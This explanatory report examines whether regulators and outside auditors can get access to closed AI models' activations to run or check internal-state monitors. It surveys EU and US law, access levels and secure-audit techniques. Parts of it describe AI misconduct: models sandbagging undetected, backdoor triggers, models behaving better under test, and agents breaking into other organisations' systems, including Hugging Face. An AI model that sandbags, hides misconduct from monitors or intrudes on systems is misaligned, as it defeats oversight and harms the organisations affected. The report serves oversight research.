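In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software there. Google therefore can't add a monitor to the model, even though the model runs on Google's machines.

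Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Google's own models, which by default lets no user data out and gives Google only anonymous statistics. At launch, Google published digital fingerprints of the software but not the software itself. A fingerprint can show that a program has changed, but not whether it contains a probe. But Google gave outside auditors access to the software and planned to let more experts inspect it. Owners of Pixel phones can see in their network logs when the phone has used the service.

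Google also offers other companies a toolkit for building protected services. The operator lists the permitted measurements in advance, and the system removes everything else. It also prevents the operator from copying the protected program's memory. The operator could therefore see how many flags a probe raised, but couldn't collect activations to train a better probe. The developer preview doesn't yet control the program's ordinary text logs, but Google plans to fix this before the full release.

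Some requests that leave a phone don't go to a protected cloud. Google offers Android developers a hybrid service that uses Gemini Nano if the phone has it and otherwise sends the request to one of Google's ordinary cloud models, according to AI Engineer (2026). Two people using the same feature of an app may therefore have different monitors and different levels of privacy. The app's maker has to plan for both cases and should tell users when their text leaves the phone.

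## What access do outside auditors get, in practice and by law?

Outside auditors usually study a closed model by sending it text, often for only about a week before its release. As of early 2026, no public report shows an outside auditor reading a closed model's activations. European law now lets the European Commission order much deeper access, probably including activations, but its publicly known requests so far have been only for information. American state laws mostly require developers to describe their own safety work.

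Nearly all current practice and law on auditor access concerns one-off evaluations, in which an auditor runs its own test prompts on one version of a model and reports the results. In standing oversight, the auditor keeps receiving activations, verdicts or logs while customers use the model. A one-off evaluation can't show whether a probe's threshold still works after the next update, or whether the developer still runs the probe.

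### What evaluators have received

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers and evaluators had made public by January 2026. All the cases below are one-off tests.

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had one week, or five business days. The EU's code of practice gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

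METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, has read models' raw reasoning in some of its tests. OpenAI also assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this.

Government bodies have learned the most about safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI let the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test several versions of their safety classifiers. The two bodies also received details of how the safeguards worked, known weaknesses, content policies and the classifiers' scores. These scores are the classifiers' outputs, so even this access let the two bodies judge a monitor's results without reading any activations.

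Some evaluators have had slightly more access to the model itself. In earlier years OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data and see the log-probabilities of its output tokens. But Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They also name no case of an auditor getting the more limited access needed to view activations but not change them. The research showing what auditors can find with internal access comes from open-weight models.

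The private red-teaming companies that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI also received only verdicts. A developer may have given someone deeper access under a confidentiality agreement, but the public record would not show it.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers and evaluators can describe evaluations more precisely. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

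| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Text in and out, raw reasoning, versions from different points in training, a version without refusal training, and the ability to switch safety classifiers off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients and raw token scores, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the classifiers |
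| Information about safeguards | Their design and measured performance | Same as AL1 | Thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Models with a step change in capabilities, or whose release depends on the result |

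How thoroughly an auditor can check a developer's probe depends heavily on its access level. At AL1, the auditor can send the same prompts with the classifiers on and off to measure the safeguards' combined effect. At AL2, it can also see how a classifier responded to each prompt and measure how many attacks in the test set that classifier misses. It needs AL3 to read the activations, train a rival probe and see where the developer set the threshold. Shire and Kim's results suggest that the threshold is worth checking after every update.

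The proposal is inconsistent about activations. Its overview of access methods classes viewing them as grey-box access, but the list for AL2, which is supposed to be the grey-box level, leaves them out. This is probably because Charnock and colleagues based AL2 on what developers had already done. The omission matters because they consider AL2 "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today", and a developer could offer everything on the AL2 list while keeping its models' activations private.

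They suggest that an evaluator at AL3 could run probes on activations to help detect sandbagging, which OpenAI's text monitors often missed in Astra. That would still be a one-off test. The levels cover evaluations of dangerous capabilities and include no access to customers' conversations.

Developers don't have to adopt a whole level at once. For example, a developer that worries about disclosing its training data could give deeper access to the model instead. The two are not full substitutes, because an evaluator who knows everything about the training data may still be unable to find a hidden backdoor without looking inside the model.

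### What the EU's code of practice requires

The three levels correspond to three standards in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter lists Samwald, Bengio and Schaake as working-group chairs. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing it is voluntary, and developers may comply by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

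Much of the chapter depends on the word "appropriate", which it defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer may meet that test in three ways:

- Best practice is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks.
- The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.
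- More innovative methods go beyond the state of the art.

Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 in that order, so they treat access to activations as beyond the state of the art. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the code but caution that meeting one of the first two standards is not always enough to comply.

AL1 looks low as a minimum for a new frontier model. The code's introduction says that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Its testing rules are stricter, requiring at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. If probes became the leading way to detect sandbagging, a developer would struggle to argue that its evaluators don't need access to activations. The standard can therefore rise without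 a change to the code, but only after someone shows that the new method works.

#### Before release

Appendix 3.4, which covers the teams that evaluate a model, contains the code's clearest reference to model internals. These teams must have adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" or other raw outputs. (Logits are the model's scores for each possible next token.) They must also get the model's raw reasoning where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer must weigh the security risks of deeper access and protect against them.

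Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. A developer must involve them unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. The evaluators must have suitable expertise and security, and agree to protect any confidential information they need.

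Appendix 3.4 also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues call this a requirement, but the wording could let a developer argue for less.

All this applies to full risk assessments, which are one-off evaluations done before a model goes on the market and again whenever the developer changes the model enough to undermine the earlier assessment.

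The developer makes the first decision about what access is appropriate, but must explain it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Its report must describe the access it gave to its own evaluators and to outside evaluators. The AI Office could therefore notice if the developer's staff had used activations to look for deception while the outside team was given only text.

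#### After release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a released model. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safety measures, along with both versions' chains of thought, if available. The developer may provide access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware or through downloadable weights. The measure does not mention activations, so an evaluator who wanted them would have to argue that the general requirement of "adequate" access covers them.

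The developer also may not retaliate against evaluators for testing in good faith or publishing what they find, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But evaluators still test the model with their own prompts, and they don't see what customers ask or what the developer's monitors flag.

Measure 3.5 makes the developer responsible for ongoing oversight. A developer that builds its model into its own products must monitor the model there. The suggested methods include privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs, and monitoring of features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought. The examples of safety measures elsewhere in the chapter include "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" and a general category for emerging methods. Neither list names activations, so a developer could comply with the code without running an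 internal-state monitor.

If a provider does run an internal-state monitor, evaluators have a reason to examine it closely, because Appendix 3.3 of the code requires tests of whether safety measures work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. For a probe, the last test should cover how well it works after the model is next fine-tuned.

### What the European Commission can demand

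The European Commission doesn't have to rely on the code, because *Article 92* of the AI Act gives it the power to evaluate general-purpose models. It has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can evaluate a model if documents don't settle whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it has to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

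The Commission may then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards. That would be a natural time to ask whether the developer runs probes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

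*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access that a European Commission order under Article 92 may cover. They include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Article 92 does not mention activations, but on any ordinary reading they are part of the system state that the regulation describes. An order may also cover every level of access that the developer's employees have. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have staff who work with activations, so the Commission could ask for the same access.

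The developer also may not impose technical limits that seriously impede an evaluator's work. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluation, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the test prompts and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider their contracts with any developer, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months, but a past contract does not automatically rule an expert out. This check makes sense for independence, but it could complicate the choice, because the people with the most experience testing closed models have often gained it by working with developers.

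#### Could this become standing oversight?

An access order must suit the aims of a particular evaluation, so Article 92 is mainly a power to examine a model, not to supervise it indefinitely, though an evaluation could last for some time. Under the regulation, the Commission also sets the method and duration for sharing "real or near real-time information" through APIs. In principle, a developer could use such a connection to send the Commission a probe's results on live traffic for several months. But the rule covers how information reaches the Commission and doesn't clearly create a separate right to a permanent feed.

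The AI Office is now exploring a more continuous arrangement, "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work with a developer over an extended period and have access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. The Commission especially welcomes people who have already done them or plan to do so soon.

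One question for the workshop is whether such access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. Evaluators might see, for example, unreleased models, internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. Activations are not listed among the examples, but an evaluator who could inspect the monitoring systems might be able to check whether a probe is running and how often it raises flags. This is still a consultation and does not require anyone to provide such access.

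#### How the Commission has used its powers

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new enforcement powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

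Some requests concerned incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, "external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". That could include questions about probes, but a company can answer questions about a probe without letting outsiders run it.

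These requests may be a first step towards an evaluation. The Act provides for direct evaluation when the information a developer supplies is not enough, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* No public account so far describes an order for access to a model. The AI Office has limited staff for such work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

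Access to unreleased models is a further difficulty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, argues that this leaves doubt about whether the Act's duties covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Stan's August article, by contrast, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts have also questioned how far the Commission's powers reach. The code helps a little because its signatories agree to assess risks during development as well. But it is still uncertain whether the Commission can order access to a model that a company never intends to sell, and such a model may be the one the company's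 own staff most need to monitor.

Cloud hosting could also complicate an order for access. Article 92 requires the model's developer to give access, but Claude on Amazon Bedrock runs on machines that Anthropic's staff can't enter, so evaluating that service would require AWS's help. Anthropic could more easily provide the same model on its own servers, but evaluators would not learn from this which monitors AWS runs.

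### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The act as passed in 2025 doesn't mention activations and sets no minimum for an evaluator's time or access, so a developer could apparently comply while giving outsiders only API access.

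SB 53 does include some continuing oversight. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials may therefore learn of problems with unreleased models, an advantage over rules that apply only at release. But they get only the developer's account and have no monitor of their own.

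New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's main duties start in January 2027. Like California's law, it mainly covers what developers tell the state and doesn't give outside auditors a general right to access a model's internals.

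Illinois may go further. Huxiu's commentary describes an Illinois measure that covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and it lists annual third-party audits among the indirect controls in state legislation. Annual audits would be more regular than a single test before release, but whether they would help with internal-state monitoring depends on what the auditor may inspect. An auditor checking that a company followed its written safety plan might need only documents and interviews.

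At the federal level, CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. No federal statute appears to require a developer to give CAISI or a private auditor access to activations, so a developer can decline to share them.

### Open-weight models

An auditor needs no special permission to read the activations of an open-weight model. Under the code, publishing the weights is one accepted way to give evaluators access after release. But publishing one version may not be enough, because Measure 3.5 also covers any version the developer has with fewer safety measures, even if it is kept private.

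The largest open-weight models can fall under the EU's strictest rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But Meta released it in 2024, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute. The model falls below the threshold of California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Huxiu notes that California counts later training towards the total, so further training could bring a model within the law.

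Having the weights doesn't let an auditor see anyone's traffic, and the developer can't see what other people's copies do. An order to the developer under Article 92 could therefore show how the published model behaves, but not which monitors each host runs. A company that only hosts the model would not normally have to answer such an order, because it is not the developer. For ongoing oversight, an auditor would need each host's cooperation or a different legal power over the host.

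### On-device models

Most models that run on phones are too small for the EU's rules on systemic risk. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

To reach $10^{25}$ operations, a model with 3 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 556 trillion tokens, far more than developers are known to use for models of that size. The code's safety chapter and the thresholds in American state laws are therefore unlikely to apply. Under Article 92, the Commission could still check whether the developer of a small general-purpose model complies with the Act's more basic duties, but these mainly concern documentation and copyright.

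A recent amendment may give the AI Office another way to get access to AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and left Article 92 unchanged. The amendment makes the AI Office responsible for many AI systems in which the same company made both the model and the product built on it. An assistant that a phone maker builds on its own model seems to fit this description. The office can order these companies to give access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside experts to help.

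However, the law excludes systems related to products covered by certain EU safety legislation, including radio equipment such as phones. The AI Office might argue that a general assistant has too little to do with the radio rules for the exclusion to apply, but this is unsettled. If the exclusion does apply, national authorities would supervise the assistant instead. They would also normally supervise an app whose maker uses someone else's open-weight model.

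Even a clear right of access would mostly allow one-off tests. An auditor could examine the assistant on a test phone, or ask the vendor for a version that exposes activations. The auditor could not monitor ordinary use unless the vendor changed the software to send data off people's phones.

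## Should regulation require activation access for outside oversight?

Regulators have a good case for requiring developers to let auditors test their internal-state monitors. They have a weaker case for requiring developers to hand over activations, because an auditor can learn most of what it needs while the activations stay on the developer's machines. Text monitors also detect harms that show in the text about as well as probes do. Concealed misconduct is the best reason to require deeper access, but the evidence that probes work is weakest for this kind of misconduct.

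The European Commission can already order deep access to a model for a particular evaluation. Governments have not yet decided whether auditors should have such access routinely or whether it should cover live traffic.

### What testing from outside can miss

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) complain that most outside testing amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". An auditor who can only send prompts learns only how the model responds to those prompts. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it misbehave only after one particular three-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible phrases of that length, far too many to try. An auditor who also has the model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards the bad behaviour, which may narrow the search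 enough to find the phrase.

Charnock and colleagues, who include Stephen Casper of MIT, build on an argument that Casper and other researchers made in 2024. Those researchers argued that auditors who can see inside a model can run stronger attacks on it, study how it reaches its answers and fine-tune it, none of which a black-box audit allows. They also argued that auditors should see how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, since readers can't otherwise tell how far to trust a clean result.

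Much of this supports access to gradients and fine-tuning more than access to activations. The two are often grouped as "white-box access", but a law could require one without the other. For activations, Charnock and colleagues cite research in which evaluators with access to a model's internal state red-teamed it more effectively than evaluators who had only text. Activations might also help auditors look for sandbagging.

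Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late. Such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Only the last problem calls for access to activations, while the first two call for someone inside the company. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from a rule requiring them.

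Another argument for requiring access is that only developers can check how their existing monitors perform on live traffic, and they have commercial reasons to prefer a favourable result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed rules for the field.

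Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a related reason for outside evaluation. The company can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. This is a sound reason to let auditors test a monitor, but they can do so without access to activations, by sending the monitor cases with known answers and checking its verdicts.

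### What could leak

Developers worry mainly about theft, because activations would help an outsider copy a model and someone could break into the auditor's computers. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who study a safety classifier learn how to get past it, and that those who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

They reply that other industries handle similar secrets with temporary accounts, access logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. They work best when the sensitive material never leaves the developer's building, which is a reason to prefer methods that run the auditor's probe at the developer's site.

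*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes one organisation's argument that auditors should have the same access as a criminal who had stolen the model, because they can't otherwise judge how much harm the thief could do. This is a reasonable standard for testing dangerous capabilities, but it is less relevant to monitoring, since a thief would run the stolen model without a monitor.

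Microsoft's German subsidiary set out the industry's objections in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, which it sent to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The draft EU code would have had developers give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with enough time, engineering support and computing power. Microsoft replied that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers choose a few assessors and hold them to strict security and confidentiality rules. It also objected to documenting how a model's architecture departs from standard practice, information it considers a trade secret.

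Microsoft wanted the code to recognise other kinds of outside assessment after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. These can find an attack that gets through, but they can't show how a probe performs on ordinary traffic or whether it is running. The paper doesn't discuss activations. Its objection to unrestricted access would apply especially to access to activations, but less to an auditor who works under restrictions.

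The privacy risk depends on whose text the model is processing. If an auditor reads activations only from its own test prompts, no user's data is involved. Standing oversight of live traffic does expose user data, because activations can be turned back into text, so they need as much protection as the conversations themselves. Microsoft warned that monitoring models after release raises privacy problems and can conflict with the obligations of customers in heavily regulated industries. A hospital, for example, may have promised its patients that no outside body will see their records. NTIA suggests collecting less data and obscuring sensitive data before storing it. For a probe, that could mean sending the auditor only a daily count of flags.

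### Cost, expertise and independence

Running one more probe takes very little computing power, but people have to connect it to the serving engine, vet the auditor, answer questions and repeat much of the work after each update. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may lack staff with the time or experience to set up secure access. They suggest giving the auditor a single contact at the company and adopting shared standards so that each audit doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

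Smaller companies also worry about paperwork. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations still found the reporting duties in the third draft of the EU code too cumbersome. Activation access could be harder for a small company to provide than any report, because a company that rents a managed service may not control the engine that runs the model. Tlaie and Farrell would start with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, which would spare most small developers.

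They also answer the objection that there aren't enough auditors, arguing that if governments wait for the profession to mature, poor practices will become established and hard to change. They point to EU law on large online platforms and medical devices, which already requires outside scrutiny of complicated software. This comparison supports outside audits in general, but it is weaker support for requiring access to activations, because source code, unlike activations, is written by people to be understood.

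Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity inside AI companies, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even with this money, training auditors who understand both probes and serving engines will take time. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

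Funding also affects independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. If developers help fund the profession that audits them, as this investment suggests they may, a regulator could collect the money through a levy so that auditors don't depend on any one client.

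### Writing an immature method into law

A law that requires access to activations might commit everyone to a technique that turns out not to matter. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Sampling responses was enough for many evaluations at the time. The researchers agreed that mature methods for interpreting a model's internals would be especially valuable for judging safety, but disagreed about how attainable such methods were. The paper's list of core features for an outside research interface includes token scores, fine-tuning and stable model versions, but not activations.

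The technique has advanced since then, but developers use probes mainly because probes take little compute, which matters when a developer has to screen everything. An auditor who examines a few thousand cases can use the better text monitor, even though it takes more compute. Much of the evidence that persuaded developers to adopt probes therefore doesn't apply to auditors.

Microsoft made a broader version of this objection, saying the draft code risked "locking in rapidly evolving safety and security practices". It asked for rules that set outcomes and leave the method to the developer. Such rules would leave room for better methods, but somebody would still have to measure the outcomes, and for sandbagging that may depend on looking inside the model.

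A developer could also meet a narrowly worded duty to provide "activations" by supplying a single layer that carries little useful information. A law could instead state the purpose, such as allowing an auditor to test for concealed underperformance, and let a regulator decide what access is needed for each model. The European Commission's orders already work roughly this way.

### How an auditor could run a probe without taking the activations

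The first option is structured access, in which outsiders reach a model through an interface that limits what they can do and take away. Bucknall and Trager's list of possible permissions includes inspecting activations and performing computations on them. Tlaie and Farrell use the phrase "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which an evaluator can run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters. An auditor could use such an interface as follows:

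1. The auditor prepares labelled texts and keeps some of them secret from the developer.
2. The developer's system runs the training texts through the model, and the auditor's code fits a probe beside it.
3. The auditor sends in the secret texts to measure the probe's accuracy and set its threshold.
4. The system runs the finished probe on the agreed conversations.
5. Only the verdicts leave the developer's machines.

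The last step limits how much can leak. If each verdict is a plain yes or no, it carries at most one bit. A million verdicts therefore reveal at most 125 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the 140 gigabytes that a 70-billion-parameter model occupies. Exact scores would reveal much more. An auditor could still use one-bit verdicts to extract something small but valuable, such as a hidden instruction, by designing many probes for that purpose, so the developer would also want to limit the number of probes.

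The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs researchers' code alongside very large models, which shows that the approach is technically feasible at scale. But its models are open, so it has no weights to protect from its users. A closed developer would need much tighter control over what the code could do and return.

#### Auditors on site

An auditor can also work at the developer's premises, using its equipment. NTIA mentions one organisation's proposal that AI oversight follow the example of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps a team inside every major bank in the city. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it "currently unfeasible". By October 2026 six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with company equipment and access similar to an Anthropic employee's.

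Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the six independent evaluators publish, though according to EconoTimes it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are clearly better than the earlier ones, which still applied to METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the new arrangement was announced. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked the review, though it removed nothing. Such a review can test a report's reasoning but can't establish whether the monitors described in the report are running.

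#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running. The developer and the auditor could agree on a program that combines the developer's model with the auditor's probe and test texts, then each load their part into the enclave. Only the agreed result would come out, so the auditor would never see the weights and the developer would never see the test texts.

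Apple and Google already serve models on protected machines to keep users' text private, so the general approach can handle real traffic. But an audit also has to protect two parties from each other, so these deployments don't show that one would succeed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that such tools probably had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. One practical difficulty is that all the parties have to be online at the same time.

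#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation without revealing the secret inputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a given response. The developer publishes a commitment, a file that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then attach a proof to any response, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof. An auditor could use this to confirm that the model they tested in March is the one customers are using in June.

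Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Proving a response | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 18.8 MB |
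| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Overhead compared with normal serving | About 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

Nobody could afford to prove every response at that price, but an auditor could ask for proofs at random. If a host cheats on a share $s$ of its requests and the auditor checks $n$ of them, the chance of catching it at least once is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

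Suppose a host handles ten million requests a day and the auditor picks one in 10,000. The host would have to produce 1,000 proofs a day, which would add about 0.7% to its computation. A host that cheated on 1% of its requests would escape detection on fewer than one day in 10,000. The host must commit to all its results before it learns which requests the auditor has picked. Otherwise, it could process only those requests honestly.

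Schemes that need less compute have the host commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen entries. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut proof time from minutes to milliseconds, although each check is less likely to catch a host that cheats.

FlashProve does not yet prove anything about probes. Adding a linear probe should add little overhead, but someone would have to extend the method and check it. The existing system also needs work, since Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the version with a formal proof and the code that runs match exactly. Even a perfect proof that a probe ran would not show that the probe detects anything.

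### Four possible duties

These tools make it possible to separate several duties that people often discuss as one.

| Duty on the developer or host | What an auditor would learn | Main risk | Served by API | Open weights | On a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over activations | Enough to train and compare its own probes | Leaks of model secrets and users' text | Workable for test prompts, but not for all traffic | Unnecessary for the public model, which an auditor can run | Requires a special test version |
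| Run the auditor's probe and return verdicts | What an independent probe flags | Use of the probe for surveillance | Good fit | Each host would have to run it | Live use would mean reports from people's phones |
| Disclose the developer's own monitor and let auditors test it | Whether the monitor in use works | Attackers learn its weaknesses | Good fit | Covers only services the developer runs | Workable on a test device |
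| Achieve a set detection result by any method | Whether the whole system meets a target | Developers tune the system to the test | Good fit | Would have to fall on hosts or deployers | Workable on a test device |

#### Handing over activations

An auditor who holds raw activations can try any number of probes and reanalyze the data when someone invents a better method. None of the other duties allows this. Test prompts produce a manageable amount of data. Five thousand prompts of 1,000 tokens each, run through a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, produce about 82 gigabytes per layer.

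Providing activations from live traffic is far more difficult. Ten million conversations of the same length would produce about 164 terabytes of activations per layer each day, or 13 petabytes for all 80 layers. An auditor could take a small sample, but would then hold, in effect, a store of users' conversations. This duty therefore makes sense for one-off evaluations, preferably on the developer's premises, but it makes very little sense for standing oversight.

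#### Running the auditor's probe

This would let an auditor check live traffic without relying on the developer's choice of labels or threshold. It is the only one of the four that could reveal a kind of misconduct in daily use that the developer's monitor wasn't designed to find.

Requiring developers to run a probe supplied by an outside auditor is the form of oversight that is easiest to abuse. A government could train a probe to flag political dissent as easily as one to flag malware, and nobody could tell from the probe's 8,192 weights which of the two it flags. Before running a probe, a developer would need to see what it was trained on and test it on ordinary conversations, including political ones. A court or an independent board might also have to approve the probe's purpose. A developer could undermine the oversight too, by feeding the probe only harmless traffic. To detect this,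 the auditor could send disguised test cases through ordinary accounts and check that each one produced a flag.

For open-weight models, an access requirement would have to apply to every host, and it would not cover people who run their own copies. For phones, it would require the device to report on its owner, which few people would accept for such an uncertain benefit.

#### Testing the developer's own monitor

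Under this approach, the developer would tell the auditor what its monitor looks for, which traffic it covers, what threshold it uses and how often it flags something. The auditor would then submit harmful and harmless cases and check the monitor's verdicts against the right answers, repeating the test after every significant update. This answers the complaint that only the developer can check its own probe, and it reveals little about the model itself. The details could help an attacker, so the auditor would have to keep them confidential and publish only its conclusions.

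A law that required tests only of companies with an internal-state monitor would discourage monitoring, because some companies might decide not to have one. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every large developer to explain how it detects each serious risk, whatever method it uses, and to disclose any serious risk it has no monitor for. Disclosure wouldn't make up for a missing monitor, but the regulator would know it was missing.

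#### Requiring a result

A regulator could instead require a developer to catch, say, at least 95% of the attacks in a secret test set while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless requests. The developer could use probes, text monitors or both. This requirement is close to what Microsoft asked for, and it would not become outdated if developers stopped using probes.

An auditor can check a monitor's error rates with a modest number of tests. A monitor with a miss rate of $m$ would catch all of $n$ independent cases with probability $(1 - m)^n$. For a miss rate of 5%, this probability drops below 5% at 59 cases. A monitor that catches 59 out of 59 therefore gives the auditor 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. Similarly, about 3,000 harmless requests without a single flag would give the same 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

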